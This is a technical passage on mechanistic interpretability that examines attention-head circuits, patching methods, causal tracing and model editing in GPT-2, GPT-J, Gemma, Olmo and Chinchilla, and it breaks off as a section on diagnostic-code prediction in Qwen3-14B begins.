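These figures give a lower limit on how much of the writing cancels. According to TransformerLens, head 10.7 makes the wrong name about seven times more likely relative to the right one, which is a write of about $-\ln 7 = -1.95$. Let $P$ be the sum of all positive writes and $N$ the combined size of all negative ones. Then

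$$P - N = 3.55, \qquad N \ge 1.95, \qquad P \ge 5.50 .$$

The gross writing, $P + N$, is at least 7.45, and at least $2 \times 1.95 = 3.90$ of it, or 52%, cancels. The true share must be higher because $N$ also includes head 11.10, which the 1.95 leaves out. If head 11.10 wrote −1, for example, the share would be 62%. Head 9.9's score equals 84% of the final total but at most 54% of the positive writing, $P$.

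### How path patching separates routes

Wang and colleagues found the same writers with an intervention. With ordinary activation patching, a change to one head can reach the logits by every available route, including through later heads. The researchers wanted to test one route at a time, so they developed path patching, which measures the effect of a sending head on a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names. Save every head's output from both runs.
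2. Run the original prompt again, but take the sending head's output from the three-name run. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and let the MLP blocks and normalisation steps recompute.
3. Record what arrives at the receiver. This can be the final residual stream or the input to a later head.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only what the receiver gets with the recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

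When the receiver is the final stream, no other head can pass the change on, so the result is close to a direct effect. It still differs from direct logit attribution because the change can pass through later MLP blocks and the final normalisation adjusts to it.

Patching heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference. The researchers named them the Name Mover heads. From the last token, they place an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy what they attend to, the researchers took the stream at a name's position after the first MLP block and calculated what each head would write if it attended only there. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each Name Mover head, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

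Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These Negative Name Movers also attend to names, but they write the copied name with the opposite sign. When the researchers reversed the sign of the heads' output, the heads scored 98% on the copying test, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the prediction less confident, because confident mistakes incur a high loss in training.

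### The heads that determine which name gets copied

A Name Mover would copy "John" just as well as "Mary", so the answer depends on which name it attends to. That depends on its query at the last token, so the researchers repeated path patching with the Name Movers' queries as the receiver.

This identified four heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They attend from the last token to the second mention of the subject, with an average weight of 0.51. They then write a vector into the last token's stream that makes the Name Movers attend less to the subject's first mention. Wang and colleagues call them S-Inhibition heads, where S stands for subject.

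These heads mainly affect the attention of later heads and write little along the readout direction themselves. Their name can be misleading. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes them as suppressing the subject's logit at the final position, which would mean they write directly against "John".

An experiment with altered prompts shows how much control they have. The researchers took the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from an altered prompt, patched them into the original run, and let everything after them recompute. The outputs carry two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where its first mention stands. By changing names and positions separately, the researchers could keep or reverse each signal:

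| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The entries are average logit differences. They are close to a simple sum,

$$D \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}},$$

where $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The formula misses the measured values by about 0.3 on average. Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself.

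In the bottom right cell, the model prefers the wrong name almost as strongly as it normally prefers the right one. The Name Movers still copy a name, but they now attend to "John". A component score on that run would again attribute the answer to the Name Movers, and would not show that four earlier heads had reversed it.

The TransformerLens notebook refines this evidence by patching either a head's attention pattern or its values, the vectors it copies from the positions it attends to, while leaving the other alone. For S-Inhibition heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the values matter, because these heads attend to the same positions but copy different information from them. For late heads 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10, the pattern matters and the values don't, so their output changes because they attend to different positions.

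Removing heads from the isolated circuit gives a similar contrast. Wang and colleagues ran the 26 heads with the outputs of all other heads replaced by averages from three-name prompts, then removed further heads in the same way. In the appendix table, the full circuit scores 2.62. Without the three Name Movers it still scores 2.11, but without the four S-Inhibition heads it scores 0.24. (The main text gives the full circuit a higher score, 3.10, but a difference of that size doesn't affect the comparison.)

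The position signal starts earlier still, at the subject's second mention. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from there to the first mention. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token after it. Here they attend to the token just after the first mention, relying on two heads that copy information from each token to the next. Patching in outputs with an altered position signal at this stage lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing so at the S-Inhibition heads. All these heads write at positions before the last token, so their outputs are not part of the last token's running total.

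If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23 and raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, that rate was only 0.4%. Wang and colleagues note that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, so it is only supporting evidence.

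### A patching plateau before the answer is written

On this task, patching the whole residual stream makes the decision appear to happen earlier than it does. TransformerLens patches it between two versions of each sentence, which differ only in the second mention of the subject. Until layer 7, patching changes the answer only when applied at that second mention. The information moves to the last token during layers 7 and 8, and from then on patching the last token restores nearly all of the logit difference.

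Florencio and Barton (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, ran the same kind of test on GPT-2 small and concluded that most of the relevant computation ends by layer 8. They describe layers 9 to 11 as preserving the result without materially changing the stream along the logit-difference direction. But in their layer-by-layer decomposition, layer 9 makes the largest positive write, and layers 10 and 11 make negative ones.

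Both measurements can be right if one drops the interpretation. After layer 8, the last token's stream contains the S-Inhibition signal but very little of the answer. The Name Movers in layers 9 and 10 then copy the name from the opening clause. That clause is identical in the two versions, so the same names are available in both runs, and the patched signal directs the Name Movers to the right one. The patching curve therefore levels off once the choice is fixed, before the model writes the answer.

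### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers at once to see whether they had missed any copying heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They ran path patching again on the damaged model and found that other heads had taken over. They picked the eight with the largest effects outside the known groups and called them Backup Name Movers.

These eight heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 act much like weak Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favours the subject, and 9.7 attends to the subject's second mention and writes negatively. The researchers selected the eight using an arbitrary threshold of 2%, and report that the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit.

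The notebook measures the same effect for one head, 9.9, by setting its output at the last token to zero. The logit difference would fall from 3.55 to 0.57 if nothing else changed, but it falls only to 2.92. Changes elsewhere therefore make up for 2.35 of the expected 2.99 drop, or 79%. Head 10.10 adds about 0.8, and head 10.7 accounts for about 1.0 by writing less against the right name. The stream becomes about 4% shorter, which scales up the remaining writes, but this adds only 0.02 to the 0.57.

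Removing one head therefore causes an 18% drop here, while removing three caused a 5% drop in the original paper. The two figures are compatible because the notebook replaced the head's output with zeros and used eight prompts, while the paper replaced outputs with their averages and used a much larger sample. In both cases, the direct scores greatly overestimate the drop.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains the negative heads' reaction. They attend to the right name because the Name Movers have already written it into the last token's stream. When the study replaced the Name Movers' contribution to the negative heads' input with one from unrelated names, the extra attention to the right name, compared with the subject's first mention, fell to 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10. Part of what 9.9 writes therefore causes the negative heads to write against it, and removing 9.9 removes both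 that part and the opposition to it.

The backup heads also make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. The 26 heads alone reach 87% of the model's logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. They could not explain these sets, which combined heads with different roles.

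### Other models and smaller circuits

Some details are specific to GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 Medium, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found a negative head, 19.1, that helps the right answer because it attends to the subject and lowers the subject's logit. This head takes its attention signals from a mostly different set of heads than the positive movers do. A negative write can help or hurt depending on which name the head attends to, so the sign of a head's copying is not enough to predict the sign of its score.

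Results can also depend on the order of the names. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits separately on prompts that name the right answer first and prompts that name the subject first. In one comparison, where a score of 1 would match the full model, a circuit found on answer-first prompts scored 0.87 on that order but 0.54 on the other. The circuit found on subject-first prompts scored 0.93 and 0.94 on the two orders. Anyone who ranks components on one word order should check the ranking on the other.

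A single head can be too coarse a unit. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the matrices of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 into directions with different functions. One direction in 9.6, for example, seems to distinguish people and things from actions. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) instead analyzes the accumulated stream. In six models, including Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, it extracts the part of the stream that controls the choice of name and finds that this part has between 7 and 21 dimensions. It doesn't identify which heads wrote the choice.

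Florencio and Barton wanted to know whether scrambling a model's inputs for privacy would also hide its circuits. They shuffled the numbering of GPT-2's tokens and trained a model of the same size from scratch on 10 billion tokens of educational text. They decomposed the logit difference by layer and by head on nearly the same eight prompts as the notebook. In the ordinary model, the main positive contributions came from heads 9.6 and 9.9 and the main negative ones from 10.7 and 11.10, as before. They report the same pattern and the same dominant heads in the scrambled model.

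A similar circuit in the scrambled model would not be surprising, because a fixed renumbering only changes which row of the embedding table belongs to which word. The matching head numbers are harder to explain. Exchanging two heads within a layer leaves the model's output unchanged, so the number 9.9 is arbitrary, and there is no obvious reason for two models trained separately on different data to have the same function at the same head number. Until someone reproduces this result, it is weak evidence that circuits survive scrambling.

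Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, tested how small a transformer can be and still do the task. He reduced the task to six-token sequences with six possible names and trained tiny models without MLP blocks or normalisation. A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 0.5, while one with two heads reached perfect accuracy. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so the result shows that two heads can represent the rule for these names, but not that they would apply it to new ones.

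One of the two heads writes roughly the sum of the two names' directions, and the other writes roughly the right name's direction minus the wrong one's. In an idealised version, the name directions are orthogonal unit vectors and the heads write $a(c + w)$ and $b(c - w)$, where $c$ is the direction for the correct name and $w$ the direction for the wrong one. Adding these outputs gives logits of $a + b$ for the correct name, $a - b$ for the wrong name and 0 for the other four. The logit difference is $2b$, so direct logit attribution credits all of it to the subtracting head. The adding head still raises both names above the four that don't appear in the prompt, but a readout direction that compares only the two names doesn't measure this effect.

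Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. The second head used the first one's output mainly to set where it attended, much as GPT-2 small's Name Movers use the S-Inhibition signal. The one-layer model can't work this way because both of its heads read the stream before either has written to it. The task therefore doesn't require separate components to determine the answer and write it, but adding a second layer is enough for that arrangement to develop.

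## Recalling a fact: from whole-state restoration to separate contributions

In the name task, the model only has to copy the right answer from the prompt. The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" doesn't contain "Seattle", so the model has to get the answer from its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where in the model this happens. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which is related to GPT-2 small but has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, numbered 0 to 47.

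### Causal tracing

Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researcher saves all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (here "The Space Needle"). The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, so later layers can hardly tell what the sentence is about.
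3. In the restored run, the noise is the same, but at one token and one layer the researcher puts back the state from the clean run. Everything after that point recomputes.

Let $P$ be the probability of the right answer. The total effect of the noise is $P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$, and the indirect effect of a state is $P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$. Averaged over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, with ten draws of noise for each, the noise lowered $P$ from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

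Restoring a whole state tests a running total. Meng and colleagues also restored MLP writes and attention writes separately. These are the peaks of the average curves:

| Restored part | Token | Peak layer | Effect (points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state, one layer | Last of subject | 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP writes, ten layers | Last of subject | 17 (centre) | 6.6 | 35% |
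| Attention writes, ten layers | Last of subject | not given | 1.6 | 9% |
| Attention writes, ten layers | Last of prompt | 32 (centre) | 8.0 | 43% |

(The last row comes from the paper's appendix, where restoration raises the probability to 16.5%. The same appendix gives 15.0% for the whole-state peak, an effect of only 6.5 points. That is also its figure for MLP writes, so it may be a copying error.)

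The whole-state curve at the subject's last token rises and then falls, although no information has left the stream. Restoration is less effective in very early layers because attention soon brings in noise from the subject's other tokens, and in very late layers because attention has already carried corrupted information to the tokens that follow. The peak at layer 15 therefore depends on both how much the state contains and how many later attention blocks can still use it, so it doesn't show that layer 15 wrote the fact.

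A further experiment gives better evidence for the role of the MLP blocks. Meng and colleagues restored a state as before but held the MLP writes at that token to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention writes in the same way did not produce this pattern. Early states seem to matter because MLP blocks at the subject's last token use them as input, while states in higher layers already include the output of those blocks.

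### Ten layers at a time

The MLP and attention rows in the table show the effect of restoring writes from ten consecutive layers together, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. Meng and colleagues used this window because restoring a single MLP or attention write generally had a negligible effect. The MLP peak at layer 17 therefore covers layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network.

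A window like this can make a sharp effect look broad. If layer 17's MLP block did all the work, every window containing it would score the same, and the curve would have a plateau from layer 12 to layer 21. A window can also turn many small effects into an apparent peak. If each layer contributed an amount $e_l$ and these amounts simply added up, the score at layer $l$ would be

$$E_l = e_{l-4} + e_{l-3} + \dots + e_{l+5}, \qquad E_{l+1} - E_l = e_{l+6} - e_{l-4}.$$

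A step in the curve between layers 17 and 18 would then depend on layers 13 and 23, not on layers 17 and 18 themselves.

The effects of restoring single writes need not add up to the effect of restoring ten together. After a single restoration, the other writes are still corrupted, and later MLP blocks respond mostly to noise. Restoring ten writes gives all ten their clean values, regardless of what the blocks would have computed. Still, the negligible effects of single restorations are evidence against one dominant layer, since restoring that layer's write alone should have helped. Meng and colleagues conclude that the decisive information accumulates across layers.

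Averaging over prompts also makes the location less precise. The best ten-layer run of MLP writes for each prompt raised the probability to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed location. Part of that gap arises because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, but the location does vary. For "Windows Media Player", for example, the information about the manufacturer comes mainly from the first word, not the last.

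Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLP blocks add stored properties of the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store a given fact equally well.

### Does tracing show where to edit a fact?

They tested the proposal by changing facts with a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats an MLP block's second matrix $W$ as a memory. The neuron activations at the subject's last token are the key $k_*$, and the block's write is the value that the key retrieves. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first searches for a write $v_*$ that produces "Paris", then changes the matrix to

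$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*},$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying by $k_*$ shows that the new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for this key. The factor $C^{-1}$ keeps changes to other memories small.

ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, completed correctly, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. They scored an edit by the share of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that it achieved:

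$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}.$$

Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit there, though they should have been if tracing found the right place to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target, yet edits in that range still worked.

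A ceiling effect accounts for some of this. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The clearest link appeared when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is very close to what causal tracing does.

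Their explanation is that tracing shows where a run carries the information, while editing requires a place from which a new write can outweigh the old ones. This is plausible because the residual stream adds the blocks' writes together. Suppose five MLP blocks each write 1 unit towards "Seattle". An edited block in another layer can write 8 units towards "Paris", which puts "Paris" ahead by 3 without removing anything. ROME searches for a write with this kind of effect. A 2022 investigation by Thibodeau similarly suggested that ROME may just insert a "loud" fact.

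Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to the earlier conjecture that middle layers are interchangeable, but Hase and colleagues find it surprising because swapping layers arbitrarily badly damages a transformer. Meng and colleagues had cited evidence that changing the order of layers makes little difference. Both claims could be right if only neighbouring or middle layers are interchangeable.

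Causal tracing is still useful despite this objection. Hase and colleagues accept that it helped to reveal the importance of the subject's last token, and editing there works better on average than editing at another token. Later editing methods, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, build on the finding about early and middle MLP blocks. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traced facts in a two-layer toy model, found higher scores for the first MLP block, and chose that block for its edits. But a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited block wrote the original answer, because edits also succeed in layers where tracing finds little effect.

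### Four kinds of contribution

Even if the MLP blocks at the subject retrieve the fact, something still has to write the answer at the last token. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) examined this step in Pythia-2.8b. They used 106 handwritten prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations, and found that several mechanisms write the answer at the same time.

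To separate them, they split each attention head's direct logit attribution score by source token, that is, by the tokens the head reads:

$$u \cdot a_{l,h} = \sum_k \alpha_k \; u \cdot \big(W_{OV}\,\hat h_{l-1,k}\big).$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the attention from the last token to token $k$, $\hat h_{l-1,k}$ is the normalised stream at token $k$, and $W_{OV}$ is the fixed matrix that turns what the head reads into what it writes. The terms for the subject's tokens add up to one subtotal, and those for the relation's tokens ("is in the country of") add up to another. A head is a subject head if its average subject subtotal for the right answer is more than ten times its relation subtotal, and a relation head if the relation subtotal is more than ten times the subject subtotal. All other heads are mixed heads.

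Subject heads write things associated with the subject, whatever the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of them still write strongly for "basketball". Relation heads raise many answers of the right kind, such as a range of countries, without favouring the correct one. Patching the strongest relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which suggests that their writes don't depend on the subject. Early results indicate that this is less true in larger models. Mixed heads do both. The MLP blocks at the last token mostly act like relation heads.

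The model's rankings show traces of these separate contributions. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, the model ranks France first, Belgium second and Paris third. Belgium is a country but the wrong one for the tower, and Paris is the tower's city rather than its country.

A made-up example with round numbers shows how the contributions can combine:

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
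| Subject heads | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| MLP blocks | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Sum | +5 | +2 | +3 |

No single row singles out Italy, but the sum of the three does. The attribution also depends on the choice of readout direction. The subject heads account for the whole lead of 2 when the readout is Italy minus Spain. They contribute zero to the lead of 3 for Italy minus Rome, which comes from the relation heads and the MLP blocks. Chughtai and colleagues make a related criticism of the two-name score in the name-task study.

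Even a perfect decomposition may therefore find no single component that recalled a fact. But the study doesn't measure how much each mechanism matters, and its threshold of ten is arbitrary. The source-token split also shows only which tokens a head reads from, not where the information in those tokens came from. By the time a mixed head reads the relation's tokens, earlier layers have often moved information about the subject into them. The same three types of head appeared in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b.

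### The capital of France in Gemma-2B

In *Logit Prisms*, Nguyễn (2024) gave Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, the prompt "The capital city of France is" and split the logits of nine capitals: Paris, Moscow, Hanoi, Dublin, Amsterdam, Tehran, Seoul, London and Tokyo. The model has 18 layers, so each city's logit is a sum of 37 terms.

Nguyễn charts these terms without listing their values. Some of the largest are a positive contribution from the embedding and an equally strong negative one from the first attention block. He suggests this is because Gemma-2B uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so the last input token strongly predicts itself until attention cancels the effect. That would explain a high score for the last token, " is", but the charted tokens are cities. A component shared by all token vectors would be a simpler explanation, since it would raise the scores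 of all the cities.

Taking the difference between two candidates' logits cancels most of what each component contributes to both. Suppose the embedding adds 40.0 to the Paris logit and 39.5 to the London logit, and the first attention block subtracts 41.0 and 40.6 respectively. Both contributions look large on the Paris logit alone, but they change the difference between Paris and London by only +0.5 and −0.4, for a net effect of +0.1.

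In the real comparison, the attention write in layer 15 separates Paris from the other eight capitals much more than the other writes do. That block has eight heads and the prompt has seven tokens, including a start marker, so its write splits into 56 terms. The term that stands out comes from head 6 reading the " France" token. The stream that head 6 reads there is the sum of the embedding and the 28 writes from the 14 earlier layers. Of these 29 terms, the embedding of " France" contributes most to Paris.

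This traces a route from the word "France", through one head's fixed matrix, to "Paris". Because the route is linear once the attention weight and the normalisation are frozen, Nguyễn could apply the same matrix to the embeddings of eight other countries. The matrix favoured each country's own capital, so the head seems to use a general mapping from countries to capitals.

The middle MLP blocks could still matter despite this result, because the embedding is only the largest single term, and the 28 writes added to it could be larger in total. Freezing the attention weight also hides anything an earlier block did to make head 6 attend to " France". Nguyễn did not remove head 6 or any other component to see whether the answer changed.

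The list of candidates also limits the result. All nine are capitals, so the comparison can't show a write that raises every capital equally, as a relation head or an MLP block might. The list also includes no French city besides Paris, so the chart would look the same if head 6 raised Lyon as much as Paris. The evidence therefore fits a subject head as well as it fits a head that specifically retrieves capitals.

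### An amplifier in GPT-2 small's last layer

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, studies the MLP block in layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 small. He argues that this block does little retrieval and instead amplifies or suppresses answers that attention has already supplied. He assigns recognisable roles to 27 of its 3,072 neurons and treats the rest as a distributed remainder.

To look for stored facts, he added up the writes of the remaining neurons on each of 160 prompts and ranked the vocabulary by the result. The right answer reached the top ten on only 18 prompts, and on none of the 15 capital-city prompts. When the right answer was Paris, the full model ranked it fifth, but these neurons alone ranked it 6,092nd. Most of the 18 were phrases with very few plausible endings, such as "300,000 km per" followed by "second".

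Rank is a strict test for a single block, and a low rank doesn't rule out that the block helps to choose the city. A write could favour Paris over every other capital and still rank it 6,092nd if it raised the logits of thousands of unrelated tokens even more. The logit difference between Paris and other capitals would show whether the block helps.

The experiment on "knowledge neurons" is stronger. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed using integrated gradients to find the neurons that store a fact. The method scales a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value and adds up how strongly the answer responds along the way. Balogh applied it to layer 11 on 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of them were among his 27, against 0.18 expected by chance, and eight neurons appeared on at least 16 of the 20 prompts. If the high-scoring neurons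 stored particular facts, they should have varied much more from prompt to prompt.

Setting the selected neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose on 17 prompts, barely changed on two and fell on one. Because this is the last layer, no later block can make up for the loss the way the backup heads did in the name task. Balogh argues that these neurons push the output towards common words such as "the", so removing them makes the factual answer more likely. Integrated gradients gave them high scores because they strongly influence the output, which doesn't mean that they store the answer.

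Whether the block helps or hurts depends on the context. Balogh measured its effect on the probability of the next token at 204,800 positions and grouped them by how many of seven frequently active neurons were firing. On average, the block raised the probability by 18.7 percentage points when none were firing and lowered it by 2.0 points when all seven were. Accuracy still improved in the second group, because the block moved the correct token into first place at 7,674 positions and out of first place at only 3,530.

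The evidence from layer 11 is not enough to support Balogh's further conclusion that ROME changes how a model routes information rather than the facts it stores. ROME normally edits earlier blocks at the subject's last token, and later attention can carry what they write to the end of the prompt. No attention block follows layer 11's MLP block, so it cannot pass a fact to a later token this way. The signal it receives from attention may include what earlier MLP blocks wrote at the subject. Balogh acknowledges that middle-layer MLP blocks can promote correct answers, and he found no comparable routing structure in GPT-2 small's other eleven layers. He predicts that larger GPT-2 models will have this structure in their final MLP block, but he has not tested this.

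## Choosing an answer: option letters, diagnostic codes and sums

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must work out which option in the prompt is right and then produce the letter next to it. Different components can perform these two steps, much as the S-Inhibition heads in the name task determined which name the Name Movers copied.

### An option letter in Olmo 7B

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied three open models: Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Olmo 0724 7B Instruct. It used 1,000 questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU, 1,000 from HellaSwag (which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage) and 105 that only require copying, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" All three models could answer the copying questions in words, so any mistake on the multiple-choice version had to come from the labels. Each question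 appeared in four versions, each with the right answer under a different letter from A to D. The analysis covers only prompts that the model answered correctly.

They applied the logit lens at the last token after every layer. They also patched the whole residual stream there between two orderings of the same question, for example from a prompt whose answer was B into one whose answer was A.

In Olmo, which has 32 layers, the patch switches the answer from A to B once it includes layer 24. Patching earlier layers doesn't change the answer, although layers 22 and 23 have a small effect on HellaSwag. Any whole-stream patch at the last token must have its full effect by the final layer, so the useful result is the layer where the answer switches. Wiegreffe and colleagues then patched attention and MLP writes separately. The effect came mainly from the attention write in layer 24, and within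 that write from a single head.

The logit lens puts the change later. The chosen letter's score rises most at layers 26 and 29, and a breakdown by block shows what each part of the network adds:

| Layer | Effect on the option letters in Olmo |
|---|---|
| 24 | One attention head largely determines which option wins |
| 26, 27 and 29 | Attention blocks widen the chosen letter's lead |
| 29 | The MLP block raises all four letters by about the same amount |
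| 31 | The layer raises every token's logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged |

The MLP block in layer 29 has a large effect on the chosen letter's own logit but adds almost nothing to its lead. In Olmo, only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer write noticeably towards any option letter.

The two orderings can't show whether layer 24 passes on the letter B or something like "the second option", because either would produce the answer B. To help separate these possibilities, Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the right answer in the same place but copied the stream from a prompt labelled A, B, C, D into one labelled 1, 2, 3, 4. If the stream after layer 24 already contained the letter, this patch should also have worked from layer 24, but the key layer was 29. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the answer and layer 29 the label at that position.

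The paper describes the later layers as increasing the probability of a letter that the model has already selected. This is accurate for the choice of option, since these layers don't change which one wins. But if layer 24 passes on only a position, the attention blocks in layers 26, 27 and 29 write the letter. A component score would attribute most of the lead to those blocks and could miss the head in layer 24. Patching finds that head but gives little information about which components write the letter.

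Unusual labels make this second stage easier to see. With the options labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's logit lens first gives some probability to A, B, C and D, which the prompt doesn't use, then switches abruptly to the prompt's labels at layer 29. Qwen does the same at layer 23 of 28. Anyone who read the running total only before the switch would report an answer the model wasn't going to give.

Within each of the three models, the important layers are much the same across the three sets of questions, but they differ between models and change with the number of worked examples in the prompt. The paper's summary for all the models is "1-3 middle layers", so the single-layer result is specific to Olmo.

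Accuracy also levelled off too early during the training of Olmo's base version. On the copying questions, it rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. The right letter's lead was still small at 100,000 and 200,000 steps, but it grew substantially before training ended at about 652,000.

### The same task in Chinchilla

A year earlier, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied the task in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 heads. Only the largest model in the Chinchilla family could use option letters. When required to answer MMLU questions by letter, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 68%. By 2024, a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters could use option letters.

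Lieberum and colleagues used direct logit attribution on six MMLU topics that Chinchilla handled well. They took each component's contribution to the right letter and subtracted its average contribution to all four. If $s_c$ is the contribution to the right letter and $\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ the average contribution to the three wrong ones, then

$$s_c - \frac{s_c + 3\,\bar s_{\text{wrong}}}{4} = \frac{3}{4}\,\big(s_c - \bar s_{\text{wrong}}\big).$$

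The score is therefore three quarters of what the component adds to the right letter's lead over the average wrong letter. A component that raises all four letters equally scores zero, so the method doesn't find the components that make the model answer with a letter at all.

Averaged over 128 prompts, 32 of the 5,120 attention heads and 13 of the 80 MLP blocks together accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. This figure excludes negative contributions, so it is not a share of the final lead.

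The largest writer is head 62 of layer 40 (L40 H62). It is one of what Lieberum and colleagues call Correct Letter heads, which attend from the last token to the label of the right option and raise that letter's logit. Other heads among the 45 attend about equally to all the labels or mostly to one fixed letter, and some late heads seem to amplify what the stream already contains. Most MLP blocks help strongly when one or two particular letters are right, but have little effect or even hurt when another letter is right, so averaging a block's effect across letters hides much of what it does.

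Another head, L24 H18, has a small direct score but a very large effect when patched. It attends from the last token to the text of the correct option, and its output helps set the queries of the Correct Letter heads. The patch came from a different question, so this output can't represent only the answer's text, which would match none of the options in the new prompt. It probably also includes something closer to the answer's position in the list.

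The Correct Letter heads' queries and keys partly fit this interpretation. For each head, three dimensions were enough to distinguish the four options. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, patching attention computed from those three dimensions still recovered between a third and a half of the loss. So the heads appear to use both a general feature for the nth item in a list and something specific to the usual letters. The heads contributed almost nothing when the labels were numbers, but Chinchilla also did poorly on those prompts.

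Both studies found components that select the option and components later in the network that write its label. Patching alone doesn't show what Olmo's head in layer 24 attends to, so it can't establish whether that head does the same job as L24 H18.

Chinchilla's component scores only moderately predicted the effects of patching the components one at a time. The two highest-scoring components had much smaller effects than their scores implied, and almost all 45 had a negative effect on prompts where B was right. Lieberum and colleagues couldn't explain either result, though they suggest that backup heads like those in GPT-2 small might be distorting the effects of single patches. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's accuracy, which is better evidence that the components matter as a group than that their scores rank them correctly.

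### The first letter of a diagnostic code

Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, studied a choice among many more options. Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model with 40 layers of 40 attention heads each, reads a hospital discharge summary and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, reasons in text, and writes codes such as N18.9 one character at a time. The first letter stands for a broad clinical area, or chapter. Only 226 of the 2,064 code mentions in the study matched one of the patient's correct codes, so the results explain how the model chooses a code, whether or not the code is right.

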